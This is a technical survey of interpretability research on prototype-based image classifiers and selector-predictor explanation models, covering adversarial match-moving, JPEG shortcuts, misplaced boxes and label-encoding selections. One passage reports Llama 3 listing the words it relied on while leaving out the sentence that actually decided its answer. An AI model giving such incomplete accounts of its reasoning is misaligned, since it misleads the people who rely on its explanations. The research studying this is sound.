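People can check the value of a named concept such as "red wing" against a photograph, but a ProtoPNet prototype has only a picture, so they have to work out what that picture has in common with the matching patch of a new photograph.

In 2021, Hoffmann and colleagues tested whether readers can rely on a ProtoPNet's comparisons between image patches. They argue that the network is interpretable only if the patches it treats as similar are exactly those that look similar to a person. When a birdwatcher points out that one bird's head looks like another's, the listener understands because both see the same resemblance. If the network matches two patches for some other reason, the reader has to look for that reason in the encoder's opaque internal vectors.

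If the equivalence holds, people should be able to see a resemblance whenever the similarity score is high, and the score should be high whenever they can see one. Hoffmann and colleagues designed an experiment to challenge each claim. They used the CUB bird photographs and built ProtoPNets on the convolutional networks ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19.

### A head on a stomach

The first experiment starts with a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that the network has found in a sensible place, such as a head prototype on the bird's head. The researchers choose another place, such as the stomach, and search for faint noise that maximises

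L = (average similarity to the prototype in the new place) − (average similarity in the original place)

No pixel may change by more than 8 of the 255 brightness levels, or about 3% of the range. The search takes 40 steps of projected gradient descent, the method also used in the 2019 attack on self-explaining networks. It adds noise only to the parts of the photograph that matter for the two similarities.

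In the published examples, people can't see the noise, but it makes the network match the head prototype to the stomach or some other absurd place. The similarity scores are high by ProtoPNet's standards, and in one case the stomach scores higher than the real head did before the noise was added. The network still names the correct species every time.

The prediction probably stays the same because ProtoPNet uses only each prototype's highest score, wherever on the grid it occurs. Suppose the head scores 4.2 and the stomach 0.6, and the noise changes these scores to 0.9 and 4.5. The prototype now contributes 4.5 to the total for its species instead of 4.2. The explanation's arithmetic is still exact, but its claim about the bird's head is now false. The 2019 attack needed a separate term to preserve the predicted digit, but here the noise tends to raise the score of the correct class.

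The main text shows only one example for each network. The appendix adds other successful ones and a larger test on 200 correctly classified photographs. For each photograph, the researchers tried to move the match for each of the five highest-scoring prototypes elsewhere. They then repeated the test on adversarially trained networks.

| Network and training | Accuracy on clean photographs | Accuracy when noise targets the class | Photographs on which a match moved |
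|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 75.8% | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 56.3% | 15.8% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34, ordinary | 79.6% | 0.0% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34, adversarial | 58.8% | 24.2% | 27.0% |

The last column uses a lenient standard, because moving at least one match out of five counted as a success. If the five attempts were independent, a success rate of about 65% for each prototype would produce the 99.5% figure. The definition of success also leaves out the predicted class. Even so, the test shows that the published examples were not rare accidents.

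Adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate by more than half, but it also lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. With ResNet-18, the share of misclassified birds rose from 24% to 44%. Few users would accept so many extra errors for steadier explanations, especially since the attack still worked on a third of the photographs.

Hoffmann and colleagues concede that this result is not very surprising, since adversarial noise is a known weakness of neural networks. The result proves that a high score is possible without a visible resemblance, but not that this happens often in ordinary photographs.

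### Compression that the explanation leaves out

The second experiment involves no attacker. Hoffmann and colleagues chose 100 of the 200 bird species at random, saved all their photographs as JPEG files at 20% quality, and left the photographs of the other 100 species unchanged. JPEG compression discards fine detail and leaves faint artefacts that people barely notice. A similar difference between classes can arise by accident when their training images come from different sources.

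After training new ProtoPNets on this mixture, the researchers took compressed test photographs that the networks classified correctly. They noted the highest-scoring prototype, then gave the network the clean version of the same photograph. In the examples they show, that prototype's score dropped sharply, although the two versions look alike to people. Different prototypes now scored highest, so the network gave a different explanation for what looked like the same picture.

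The accuracies show how much the networks had come to depend on compression:

| Network | Test photographs compressed as in training | All test photographs clean |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The photographs of the 100 uncompressed species are the same in both tests, so the whole loss comes from the other 100 species. If both halves contain the same number of photographs, a drop of 35 points over all species means a drop of about 71 points for the affected ones. The networks were also more accurate on the mixed photographs than ordinary ProtoPNets are on clean ones. A likely reason is that the network could use the artefacts to narrow its choice to 100 species.

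The explanation does not show that artefacts from saving the image file affected the score. A reader sees one bird's head beside another with a high score, and will probably credit the shape of the beak or the colour of the feathers. The explanation is causally faithful, because the score was part of the computation, but it is not semantically faithful, because the vector for "this head" also encoded the artefacts. The projection step, which ties each prototype to a real training patch, does not prevent this, because the real patch contains the artefacts too.

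Hoffmann and colleagues consider this more dangerous in medicine than in birdwatching. Anyone can see that a bird's stomach is not its head, but a doctor who hopes to learn about a disease from a network's comparisons may have no independent way to check them. The researchers suspect that the noise typical of MRI and ultrasound images could cause similar problems, but they did not test this.

The repair for compression is much less demanding than adversarial training. The researchers compressed each training image with a probability of 50%, regardless of species, so that compression artefacts no longer indicated the class. Accuracy on clean photographs was 76.3%, 77.7% and 76.3% for the three networks, at most two points below that of ordinary ProtoPNets. The similarity scores became much less erratic but still differed somewhat between clean and compressed copies. This repair also requires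 the developer to know about the artefact in advance.

### Naming the property that made two patches match

A reader could notice such a problem more easily if the explanation stated why two patches matched. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues had already proposed a way to do this in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020). They point out that a picture of a white pelican's head doesn't show whether the prototype stands for a white neck, an orange beak or the beak's shape. People tend to judge similarity by shape, while several studies found that convolutional networks rely heavily on texture.

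Their method changes one visual property of a photograph at a time and measures how far the similarity score falls. It covers five properties:

- For contrast, it blends every pixel with the photograph's average grey.
- For saturation, it averages the photograph with a black-and-white copy.
- For hue, it shifts the colours, which turns a blue bird purple, for example.
- For shape, it bends the photograph along a wave.
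- For texture, it applies a filter that smooths away fine patterns but keeps the outline.

The importance of the property for this photograph is g − ĝ, where g is the original score and ĝ is the score after the change. The method compares the prototype with the same patch before and after the change, so the match can't move to a different patch.

One of their examples concerns a prototype from the spotted catbird, a green bird with a dotted pattern. The network matched it with a patch of a differently coloured bird from another species, which a person might consider a mistake. With invented scores, the analysis might look like this:

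| Changed property | Score before | Score after | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 5.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Contrast | 5.0 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Shape | 5.0 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| Saturation | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| Hue | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0.1 |

Nauta and colleagues found that the dots produced the match for this prototype and that the colour hardly mattered.

To describe a prototype in general, they average the importance over all training photographs, weighting each photograph by its original score. Suppose a change lowers the score from 5 to 3 in one photograph and leaves it at 0.5 in another, where the feature is absent. A plain average gives an importance of 1.0, which understates the effect because the change could not affect a feature missing from the second photograph. The weighted average is (5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0) / 5.5 ≈ 1.8.

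Nauta and colleagues report that these descriptions often agree with what people see in the prototype, and help most where the picture alone would mislead. But the method can only report the five properties it tests. In the compressed bird images, the smoothing filter might remove the JPEG artefacts. The method would then report that texture mattered, and a reader would probably assume this meant the texture of the feathers.

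The altered photographs, such as one of a bird bent along a wave, are also unfamiliar inputs for the network, so part of the fall in the score may reflect the distortion itself. The method is also a post-hoc explanation, which means people need a second explanation to read the built-in one correctly.

### Boxes drawn in the wrong place

The box on the photograph can also be misleading. It marks the grid cell whose score the network used, but that score may depend on pixels from anywhere in the photograph.

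In *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) tested the boxes that ProtoPNet and ProtoTree use to mark matches. Like ProtoPNet, ProtoTree compares patches with prototypes, but it uses each comparison to choose a branch in a decision tree instead of adding up the scores. To mark a match, ProtoTree keeps only the highest-scoring grid cell and enlarges it.

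If a drawing method marks the right pixels, removing them should lower the similarity score. The researchers blacked out the pixels each method ranked as most important, in steps of 0.1% up to 2% of the photograph, and measured the share of the original score that remained, averaged over the steps. A value near 1 means the marked pixels hardly affected the score. They stopped at 2% because larger black areas could make the network behave unpredictably.

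They compared the default boxes with two methods that trace the score back through the network to the pixels. Prototypical relevance propagation (PRP) distributes the score backwards layer by layer, while SmoothGrads averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the photograph. Random pixels served as a baseline. The table gives the results for patches in new photographs, with ResNet-50 as the convolutional network.

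| Model and data | Default box | PRP | SmoothGrads | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| ProtoTree, cars | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

ProtoTree's default boxes were barely better than random pixels. ProtoPNet's did better on the birds, partly because the researchers had cropped those photographs, so a misplaced box would still often land on the bird. PRP did best in every row, although blacking out its pixels still left more than 60% of the score. A prototype may depend on an area larger than 2% of the photograph. For the prototypes' own training photographs, blacking out PRP's pixels in less than 2% of the photograph reduced the score by 80% in ProtoPNet with ResNet-50, but the same reduction in ProtoTree required blacking out around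 7%.

The researchers also counted how many pictures seemed to show background. Using the bird outlines in the CUB dataset, they counted a picture as background if less than 5% of its marked pixels lay on the bird.

| Model | Pictures | Default box | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | Prototypes | 35.4% | 0.5% |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | Patches in new photographs | 51.9% | 0.5% |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | Prototypes | 2.1% | 1.4% |
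| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | Patches in new photographs | 8.8% | 8.0% |
| ProtoPNet, VGG-19 | Prototypes | 15.4% | 10.0% |
| ProtoPNet, VGG-19 | Patches in new photographs | 23.3% | 16.6% |

A user who trusted ProtoTree's default boxes would conclude that the model recognises many birds by the branches they sit on. According to PRP, this was true of only one prototype. Imprecise boxes can also hide a real bias, such as a watermark that appears mainly in the photographs of one class, as in earlier work that Xu-Darme and colleagues cite in the longer version of their study. Even with PRP, a better drawing method, a tenth of ProtoPNet's prototypes still showed background when the model used VGG-19.

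The problem probably affects other models, because at least four later prototype networks reused ProtoPNet's code for drawing boxes. This code is fairly easy to replace because the predictions do not depend on it. But the replacements, PRP and SmoothGrads, are saliency methods, the kind of post-hoc explanation that prototype networks were supposed to make unnecessary. Xu-Darme and colleagues conclude that such networks are not currently explainable by design. They add that a correctly placed box would not prove that the network's decision is based on anything people can understand.

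### Changing only the pixels outside the box

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, changed pixels that were not supposed to matter, whereas Xu-Darme and colleagues removed pixels that were. They took the prototype with the highest score in each CUB test photograph and drew a box around the top 10% of its similarity values. They then changed only pixels outside the box, searching for the changes that would lower the prototype's score the most. If the score depended only on what was inside the box, none of these changes would lower it.

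They measured three effects on the explanation. For the location change, they divided the area shared by the old and new boxes by the total area the two boxes cover, and subtracted the result from 1. The score change is the percentage by which the prototype's score falls. The rank change is how many more prototypes from other species now score higher than this one. They also measured accuracy before and after the changes.

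In the original ProtoPNet, the score fell by 23.7% on average, the box moved by 24.0%, and 13.5 more prototypes from other species overtook the one that had been on top. Accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%, although the search attacked only one prototype, not the prediction. The score therefore depends on more than the region the user sees.

This attack could change the image more than the earlier one that matched heads to stomachs. It allowed a total change of 0.4 per pixel, about 13 times the earlier limit if both use a scale from 0 to 1. Such changes may be easy to see, but that matters less here than in a test of what people find similar, because even a visible change outside the box should not affect a score that supposedly comes from inside it. However, the attack searches for the changes that lower the score most, so the average fall of 23.7% does not mean that the surroundings contribute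 about a quarter of the score in normal use.

Sacha and colleagues also tried to repair the networks themselves by adding two steps to the training. The first step passes each photograph through the network twice, once in full and once with everything outside the marked region blacked out. It then penalises the difference between the two similarity maps s and s̄:

L_align = ‖s − s̄‖

The second step, masking augmentation, covers one to six random rectangles with grey or noise in half of the training photographs. This teaches the network to recognise a bird without seeing all of it. The table compares the original models with the best repaired versions.

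| Model | Version | Location change | Score change | Accuracy before and after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Original | 24.0% | 23.7% | 76.4% → 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet | Repaired | 8.5% | 1.7% | 76.5% → 74.0% |
| ProtoTree | Original | 27.7% | 6.5% | 82.5% → 70.4% |
| ProtoTree | Repaired | 20.7% | 1.7% | 82.9% → 78.0% |
| ProtoPool | Original | 31.8% | 11.2% | 80.8% → 76.0% |
| ProtoPool | Repaired | 30.0% | 8.4% | 81.2% → 77.4% |
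| TesNet | Original | 16.0% | 3.4% | 81.6% → 75.8% |
| TesNet | Repaired | 9.0% | 0.1% | 82.6% → 81.5% |

Unlike adversarial training, the repair did not reduce accuracy on unaltered photographs. For ProtoPNet on birds, most of the reduction in score change came from the random rectangles. Without the alignment penalty, they cut the change from 23.7% to 5.0% and raised accuracy on unaltered photographs to 78.6%. On photographs of cars, the rectangles alone left the score change almost the same, at about 28%, but adding the alignment penalty reduced it to 1.3%. The extra pass through the network lengthened training by 40% on average.

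ProtoPool, which shares prototypes between species, benefited least. Its score for a prototype is the highest similarity on the grid minus the average similarity, so a prototype that matches everything equally well scores zero. ProtoPool's boxes moved the most of the four, before and after the repair, even though this rule was supposed to keep prototypes focused on small regions. TesNet was already fairly stable. It measures similarity by projecting a patch's vector onto the prototype instead of measuring the distance between them. Sacha and colleagues suspect that this explains the difference, because removing TesNet's special training terms had little effect on its score change.

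A well-aligned box corrects only the location of the explanation. A repaired network trained on the compressed bird images could still match two heads by their JPEG artefacts, because the artefacts are also inside the box.

### What people can predict from a prototype

These tests use gradients and bird outlines to judge explanations meant for people. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) compiled 22 automatic measures, 13 of them new, for ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and a later model called PIP-Net. In addition to birds and cars, they used a set of animal photographs, split so that the backgrounds differ between training and testing. This split can show whether a model learned prototypes of the animals or of their surroundings. They drew the prototypes with PRP instead of the default boxes.

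Automatic measures can't show whether people understand a prototype. Schlinge and colleagues note that confirmation bias and subjective interpretation make it hard for users to guess a model's prediction from its explanation, and they don't yet consider these models reliable enough to assist human decisions. They also point to HIVE, a framework for testing visual explanations with people that Kim and colleagues published in 2022.

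In *DisParQ*, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) based part of their user study on HIVE. They recruited 120 native English speakers through an online platform to compare their model, DisParQ, with PIP-Net and with CFM, a model that names its concepts using a text vocabulary. The study didn't include ProtoPNet or ProtoTree.

DisParQ uses a large image network without changing it. It divides each photograph into regions and assigns every location to exactly one of at most 16 concepts, chosen from a learned list of 1,024. The concepts have no names, so people see them as collections of image patches, like prototypes.

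Each participant answered 42 questions. In half of them, participants saw patches representing one concept and rated from 1 to 5 how consistently the patches showed the same feature. In the other half, they also saw a new photograph with four marked regions and had to choose the one that matched the concept, or "none of the above". The correct answer was the region where the model had found the concept. Participants did not see the models' names, and the photographs were the same for all three models.

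| Model | All questions | Birds | Cars | Mixed objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisParQ | 69.1% | 65.0% | 72.9% | 69.3% |
| PIP-Net | 60.1% | 63.6% | 63.6% | 53.2% |
| CFM | 51.5% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 48.6% |
| Guessing among the four regions | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

People did much better than chance with every model, so the concepts conveyed something about where the models would find them. But even with the best model, people answered almost a third of the questions wrong. On birds, where prototype networks have been studied most, DisParQ's advantage over PIP-Net was too small to be statistically reliable. Participants also rated DisParQ's concepts the most consistent overall, but they rated all three models similarly low on the mixed objects. The researchers were testing their own method, and each participant saw only seven concepts per model for each type of question.

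The task tests whether people can predict a location, not whether they can predict or explain the model's answer. Someone who sees several heads can pick out the head in a new photograph without knowing which property of the head the model uses. Participants could do the task even with the compressed bird images, because they would still find the heads.

With each concept, DisParQ also passes on an attribute that describes how the concept looks in the photograph. The attribute consists of 16 code numbers with 64 possible values each, so it can carry up to 96 bits, while choosing one concept from 1,024 takes only 10. Removing the attributes reduced accuracy by 12.2 percentage points in one test. The researchers also found that the attributes of a single concept group together by the class of the photograph. A concept that people recognise as "head" can therefore come with a code that contains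 much of the information about the species. The user study did not test whether people understand these codes.

Pardyl and colleagues warn that even visually coherent concepts may encode misleading correlations, and that concepts alone do not show that a prediction is reliable.

### Removing bad prototypes

Once users have identified a bad prototype, the obvious response is to remove it. ProtoPNet's designers used an automatic rule to delete prototypes that seemed to show background, and Schlinge and colleagues evaluated the network both with and without this step. Proto-RSet, a method Donnelly and colleagues introduced in their 2025 paper on Rashomon sets, lets users reject prototypes themselves without retraining the whole network.

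In this architecture, setting a prototype's weight to zero removes it completely, because its score then can't contribute to the total for any species. Few other forms of explanation let a user change the model so directly.

But users have to decide which prototypes to remove by looking at the pictures. The ProtoTree that Xu-Darme and colleagues tested had about 200 prototypes. With the default boxes, a careful user would reject about 70 of them for showing branches or sky, while PRP suggests that only one should be rejected. Correct boxes would prevent this mistake, but they wouldn't help with a prototype that looks right and matches for the wrong reason. In the compression experiment, the prototypes showed heads and other parts of birds, so a user checking them would have had no reason to remove any. Clean and compressed heads look almost the same, and only the scores for the same photograph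 with and without compression revealed the difference.

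## Attempts to stop selectors from encoding the answer, 2021 to 2026

Compressing the bird photographs at random helped because compression then no longer indicated the species. Researchers have tried a similar fix on selector-predictor models, in which the selector's choice of words can encode the answer. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved how short such a code can be, then trained the predictor on randomised selections.

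### One selected pixel can announce the class

Jethani and colleagues examined two methods, L2X and INVASE, which train a selector and a predictor together, much like the 2016 model. L2X selects a fixed number of inputs, while INVASE lets the number vary between examples and penalizes each input selected. On MNIST, L2X classified 96.0% of the digits correctly from a single pixel per image. The brightness of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits, so the information must have come from the choice of pixel.

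Their lemma describes when this is the best solution. Suppose an input has D features that fully determine which of K classes it belongs to, and K is no larger than D. If the training objective penalises every additional selected feature, an optimal model selects at most one.

For example, suppose images have ten pixels, numbered 0 to 9, and there are ten classes with the same numbers. The selector reads the whole image, determines its class and passes on pixel k to encode class k. The predictor ignores the pixel's brightness and outputs its number. Every prediction is right, so no other model can predict better. A model that selects two or more pixels for some images incurs a higher penalty without predicting better, so it can't be optimal.

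The general proof counts the available messages. The number of masks that select at most j of D features is

C(D, 0) + C(D, 1) + … + C(D, j)

where C(D, i) is the number of ways to choose i features out of D. For j = 1 the sum is D + 1, or 11 in the small case, because selecting nothing is a message too. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, which gives 785 messages with at most one pixel and 307,721 with at most two. The lemma assumes that the predictor can tell a hidden pixel from a visible black one, for instance because hidden pixels carry a marker that never occurs as a real brightness.

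A selector can encode its prediction in its choice of words even when the labels are uncertain. A 100-word review has 101 masks that select at most one word, enough to represent every whole percentage from 0 to 100. The predictor could then output a sensible probability that each review is positive without using any of the words themselves.

Jethani and colleagues also proved that joint training can hide a feature that determines which other features matter. Their example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If a patient with chest pain has an abnormal troponin value, heart imaging helps predict whether the patient will die, but if the value is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can read the troponin value and pass on only the relevant image. The predictor can then infer from the type of image whether troponin was abnormal, so the selector can leave troponin out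 to avoid a larger penalty, and a doctor reading the explanation would not learn that it played a part.

These results concern the optimum of the training objective, which real training may not reach. On MNIST, INVASE seemed to optimise poorly and selected much the same pixels for every digit.

### Training the predictor on random selections

The remedy, REAL-X, separates what the two networks learn from. The predictor maximises

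E[ log p(y | m(x, r)) ], where each rᵢ is 1 with probability ½

and the selector maximises

E[ log p(y | m(x, s)) − λ Σᵢ sᵢ ]

Here m(x, r) is the input with its unselected features hidden, r is a mask drawn by coin toss, and s is the selector's own mask. Training never fits the predictor's weights to s. In the small case, the predictor now receives pixel 4 with images of every class, so the pixel's presence carries no information about the class, and the predictor can learn only from its brightness. The selector is therefore not rewarded for using pixel 4 to signal class 4.

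With enough data and capacity, the predictor learns the true probability of each class given the values of any set of features. Jethani and colleagues trained a separate network in the same way to score the selections of other methods, and called this score EVAL-X. To check EVAL-X, they trained one model for each of the 2,048 possible subsets of features in artificial data with 11 features. EVAL-X gave slightly lower scores than these specialised models, but both ranked REAL-X first on all three datasets.

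The table shows accuracy on MNIST, first with each method's own predictor and then with the EVAL-X network. BASE-X is a control that uses the same optimisation technique as REAL-X but trains its two parts together.

| Method | Own predictor | EVAL-X network |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |

Given only the pixels L2X selects, a network that hasn't learned its code predicts the label about as well as by guessing. The comparison somewhat favours REAL-X, because its selector trains against the same kind of predictor that does the scoring. BASE-X shows that the gain came from training the selector and predictor separately, not from the optimisation technique.

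On the artificial data, one feature decided which of the others determined the label. REAL-X selected this feature every time, while the jointly trained methods selected it in 24% to 62% of cases. REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features than INVASE. They made up as much as 10.7% of REAL-X's selections, compared with at most 3.1% of INVASE's.

Jethani and colleagues then tested the methods on chest X-rays, half of them from patients with an enlarged heart. L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% with EVAL-X, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Two radiologists looked at the selected areas of 50 X-rays and ranked the four methods by whether those areas were sufficient for the diagnosis. REAL-X had the best average rank at 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. The rankings mainly measure plausibility, but here they agree with the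 EVAL-X results, which require no human judgement.

### What counts as encoding

REAL-X came with a test for encoding but did not define it. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) says that an explanation encodes if the selector's choice of features carries information about the label beyond what the values of those features carry.

Write v for a set of features, x_v for their values, and E_v for a variable that is 1 when the selector chooses exactly this set and 0 otherwise. An explanation method is encoding if there is a positive probability of selections for which

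y depends on E_v, given x_v

Learning that the selector picked the values then changes the probability of the label, even for someone who already knows the values. The word "disappointed" in the earlier Iran example meets this definition, because it was a far more reliable sign of a negative review when the selector had picked it.

Puli and colleagues' main example has three fair coins, a, b and c, each showing 0 or 1. With probability 0.9, the label copies a if c is 1 and b if c is 0. The explanation shows only the coin that the label probably copied, so c remains hidden. Among all cases with a = 1, the label is 1 in 70%, because it follows a only half the time and otherwise follows b, which is independent of a. But the selector shows a only when c is 1, so for a reader who sees "a = 1" in an explanation, the selection itself raises the probability that the label is 1 to 90%.

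The definition also implies that if a non-encoding explanation predicts the label well, the displayed values must be what predicts it. But a non-encoding explanation can still be uninformative. For example, a selector that always passes on the first word of a review can't encode anything, but that word is usually a poor predictor of the verdict.

### Scores that miss a code

Puli and colleagues use the definition to evaluate the scores used to rate explanations. They call a score a weak detector if the highest-scoring explanation never encodes the answer, and a strong detector if every non-encoding explanation scores above every encoding one.

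Two of the scores they examine, ROAR and one based on FRESH, measure how well the unselected features predict the label, and an explanation gets the best possible score if they don't predict it at all. In the coin example, if c is 1 and the selector takes a, the remaining coins b and c together predict the label no better than chance. The encoding explanation therefore gets the best possible score, so neither score is even a weak detector. The third network of 2019, which also reads the unselected features, would not detect the encoding either.

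EVAL-X is the average logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so values closer to zero are better. It is a weak detector of encoding. An explanation can get the best possible score only if the selected values alone predict the label as well as the whole input does, so the choice of which values to select can add no further information about the label. But people usually want short explanations, and a limit on length can make the best score unreachable.

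| Coins shown | Encodes? | EVAL-X | Penalty | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The copied coin and c | no | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| The copied coin alone | yes | −0.44 | 2.04 | −2.48 |
| Always c alone | no | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

Among the explanations that show one coin, the encoding one has the better EVAL-X score. STRIPE-X, Puli and colleagues' score, subtracts a penalty equal to α times the information that E_v gives about the label once the values are known. In the coin example, this information is about 0.10 (in natural logarithms), and they set α to 20.

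They also tested the scores on pictures made of four patches. Each picture's label, "dog" or "cat", comes from one of two animal photographs on the right, and the colour of the left half determines which one.

| Patches shown | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the deciding animal | no | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom right | no | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
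| A patch whose position gives the answer | yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The patch that best supports the prediction | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| The deciding animal without the colour | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

A non-encoding explanation should never have a STRIPE-X score below −0.69, the score for predicting "dog" or "cat" without any input. All three encoding explanations score below this threshold, but the last one only narrowly. With α = 10 instead of 20, it would score about −0.64, above the threshold. For any given pair of an encoding and a non-encoding explanation, the theorem behind the score guarantees that some α ranks them correctly, but it does not provide one value that works for all pairs. The score also depends on learned estimates of the probabilities, and a large α magnifies any error in them.

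Puli and colleagues then applied STRIPE-X to REAL-X. When they limited REAL-X to one patch, it selected the deciding animal and left out the colour for every picture in the dataset. Training the predictor on random selections stops it from learning a code, but the selector can still base its choice on a feature that it leaves out of the selection.

The coin example shows when this will happen. A jointly trained predictor can infer c from the choice of coin, so showing c is never worth the penalty, however small. REAL-X's predictor can't infer c this way, so showing it as well raises the score from −0.44 to −0.33, which is worthwhile only if the penalty λ for an extra coin is below about 0.12. REAL-X therefore reveals the deciding feature when λ is small and tends to hide it when users set λ high to get very short explanations.

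A language model can make the same omission without any joint training. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3 to judge film reviews of the form "My day was … and the movie was …", which ended with either "that is it" or an instruction to swap the two adjectives, and to list every word it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but not the closing sentence that determined which adjective applied. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the threshold. These explanations are post-hoc, but they would mislead a reader in the same way a selector's would.

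### Replacing hidden values with random ones

REAL-X's predictor also has to work with any subset of the features, which is hard because 100 features have about 10³⁰ subsets. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) returns to joint training and changes what the predictor sees in place of a hidden feature.

They trace the leak to the practice of replacing every unselected feature with the same value, usually zero. In their example, a café's profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate if the temperature is below 20 °C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea if it is warmer. The temperature matters every day, but if the selector sets it to zero on every warm day, the predictor can learn to treat zero as "warm". The model then stays just as accurate and avoids the penalty for selecting temperature on those days.

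The intended objective measures how well the profit can be predicted from the selected values alone, and hiding the temperature would make that prediction worse. The actual objective measures the error of a predictor that also sees which values are missing. If 60% of days are warm and each selected feature adds a penalty of 0.05, hiding the temperature on warm days lowers the actual loss by 0.03 on average. The actual objective therefore favors a model that marks the temperature as unimportant on most days. Ellinson and colleagues derive a lower bound on how often such a model can misidentify important features, and report that the measured rate was often close to that bound.

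Their own model, Hide&Seek, fills the gaps with values drawn at random from the data. It computes

zⱼ = mⱼxⱼ + (1 − mⱼ)x̂ⱼ

for each feature, where xⱼ is the real value, x̂ⱼ the random one and mⱼ a number between 0 and 1. On a day with 26 °C and a random draw of 12 °C, the predictor receives 12 if m is 0 and 24.6 if m is 0.9. A temperature of 12 °C looks like any other, so it doesn't tell the predictor that the selector has hidden something. Because m varies smoothly, gradients pass through the selection, and both networks can train together. The penalty on m starts near zero and grows with the square of the elapsed training time, so the model first learns to predict and only later to select sparingly.

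The protection is complete only under two conditions. First, the random values have to fit the features that remain visible. Ellinson and colleagues draw each value independently because this is much easier, so the predictor may receive a freezing temperature alongside record sales of iced tea. It could in principle learn to recognise such combinations as a sign that the temperature is hidden. Their experiments, which included strongly correlated features, showed no such leakage.

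Second, their argument assumes that each m is exactly 0 or 1. When m is 0.5, z is the average of two independent values and has half the variance of the original feature, which a predictor might also detect. A partial mask also no longer guarantees that a masked feature is excluded, since a feature with m = 0.1 still influences the prediction a little. Even if masking were undetectable, the problem that Puli and colleagues found in REAL-X would remain, because with a strong enough penalty on selections, hiding the temperature can still lower the loss.

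### When a poor selection holds itself in place

Joint training can also go wrong when the selector isn't encoding the answer. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) describes a problem it calls interlocking, in which a selector that starts badly can't recover. The predictor trains only on what the selector passes on. If this is a weak clue, the predictor becomes good at using it and remains bad at using a strong one. If the selector then switches to the strong clue, the result is worse, so it returns to the weak one.

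They illustrate it with a text of two sentences, of which the first is the better evidence. These are the losses in their example:

| | Predictor fitted to sentence 1 | Predictor fitted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector passes on sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector passes on sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

The lowest possible loss is 1. But if both networks have settled on sentence 2, with a loss of 2, neither can reduce the loss by changing alone.

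The researchers prove that this follows from the shape of the objective. Let π be the probability that the selector passes on sentence 1. For a fixed predictor, the average loss is a straight line in π. It is π + 20(1 − π) for the predictor fitted to sentence 1 and 10π + 2(1 − π) for the other. Using the best predictor at each π gives the lower of the two lines, which starts at 2, rises to 7.33 at π = ⅔ and falls to 1 at π = 1. The minimum of a set of straight lines is always concave, so it can have a peak between its endpoints but never a dip. A selector that starts near π = 0 would have to pass through higher losses to reach π = 1, but gradient steps only reduce the loss.

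The theorem allows for cases without a hill. If a predictor could use both sentences well, its loss would run in a straight line from 2 to 1, and the selector could easily move along it. But in practice, a predictor gets little chance to learn from sentences that the selector rarely passes on.

The proposed repair, A2R, adds a second predictor that reads the whole text. The selector gives each sentence or word a weight. The second predictor uses these as attention weights, so every part of the text contributes to its prediction, while the first predictor receives only the parts with the highest weights. The first predictor minimises its own loss plus λ times the disagreement between the two predictions. The selector and the second predictor minimise the second predictor's loss plus the same disagreement term. After training, the program discards the second predictor, so the final prediction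 again depends only on the selected text.

To test the repair, the researchers sabotaged the training on beer reviews in two ways. In one, they first trained the predictor on only the opening sentence, which usually describes the beer's appearance, although the task was to rate its smell or palate. In the other, they added a comma or full stop to the start of each review, and this mark matched the label in up to 80% of cases. The table gives F1, measured against the words people had marked, and the share of reviews in which the model selected the first sentence.

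| Sabotage and task | 2016 model: F1 | 2016 model: first sentence | A2R: F1 | A2R: first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds of pretraining, palate | 5.5 | 63.9% | 45.5 | 27.5% |
| 20 rounds of pretraining, smell | 11.0 | 80.5% | 46.3 | 41.5% |
| 20 rounds of pretraining, palate | 0.6 | 100.0% | 0.6 | 97.0% |
| 80% punctuation, smell | 3.4 | 99.9% | 53.2 | 29.8% |
| 80% punctuation, palate | 0.6 | 100.0% | 43.5 | 29.6% |

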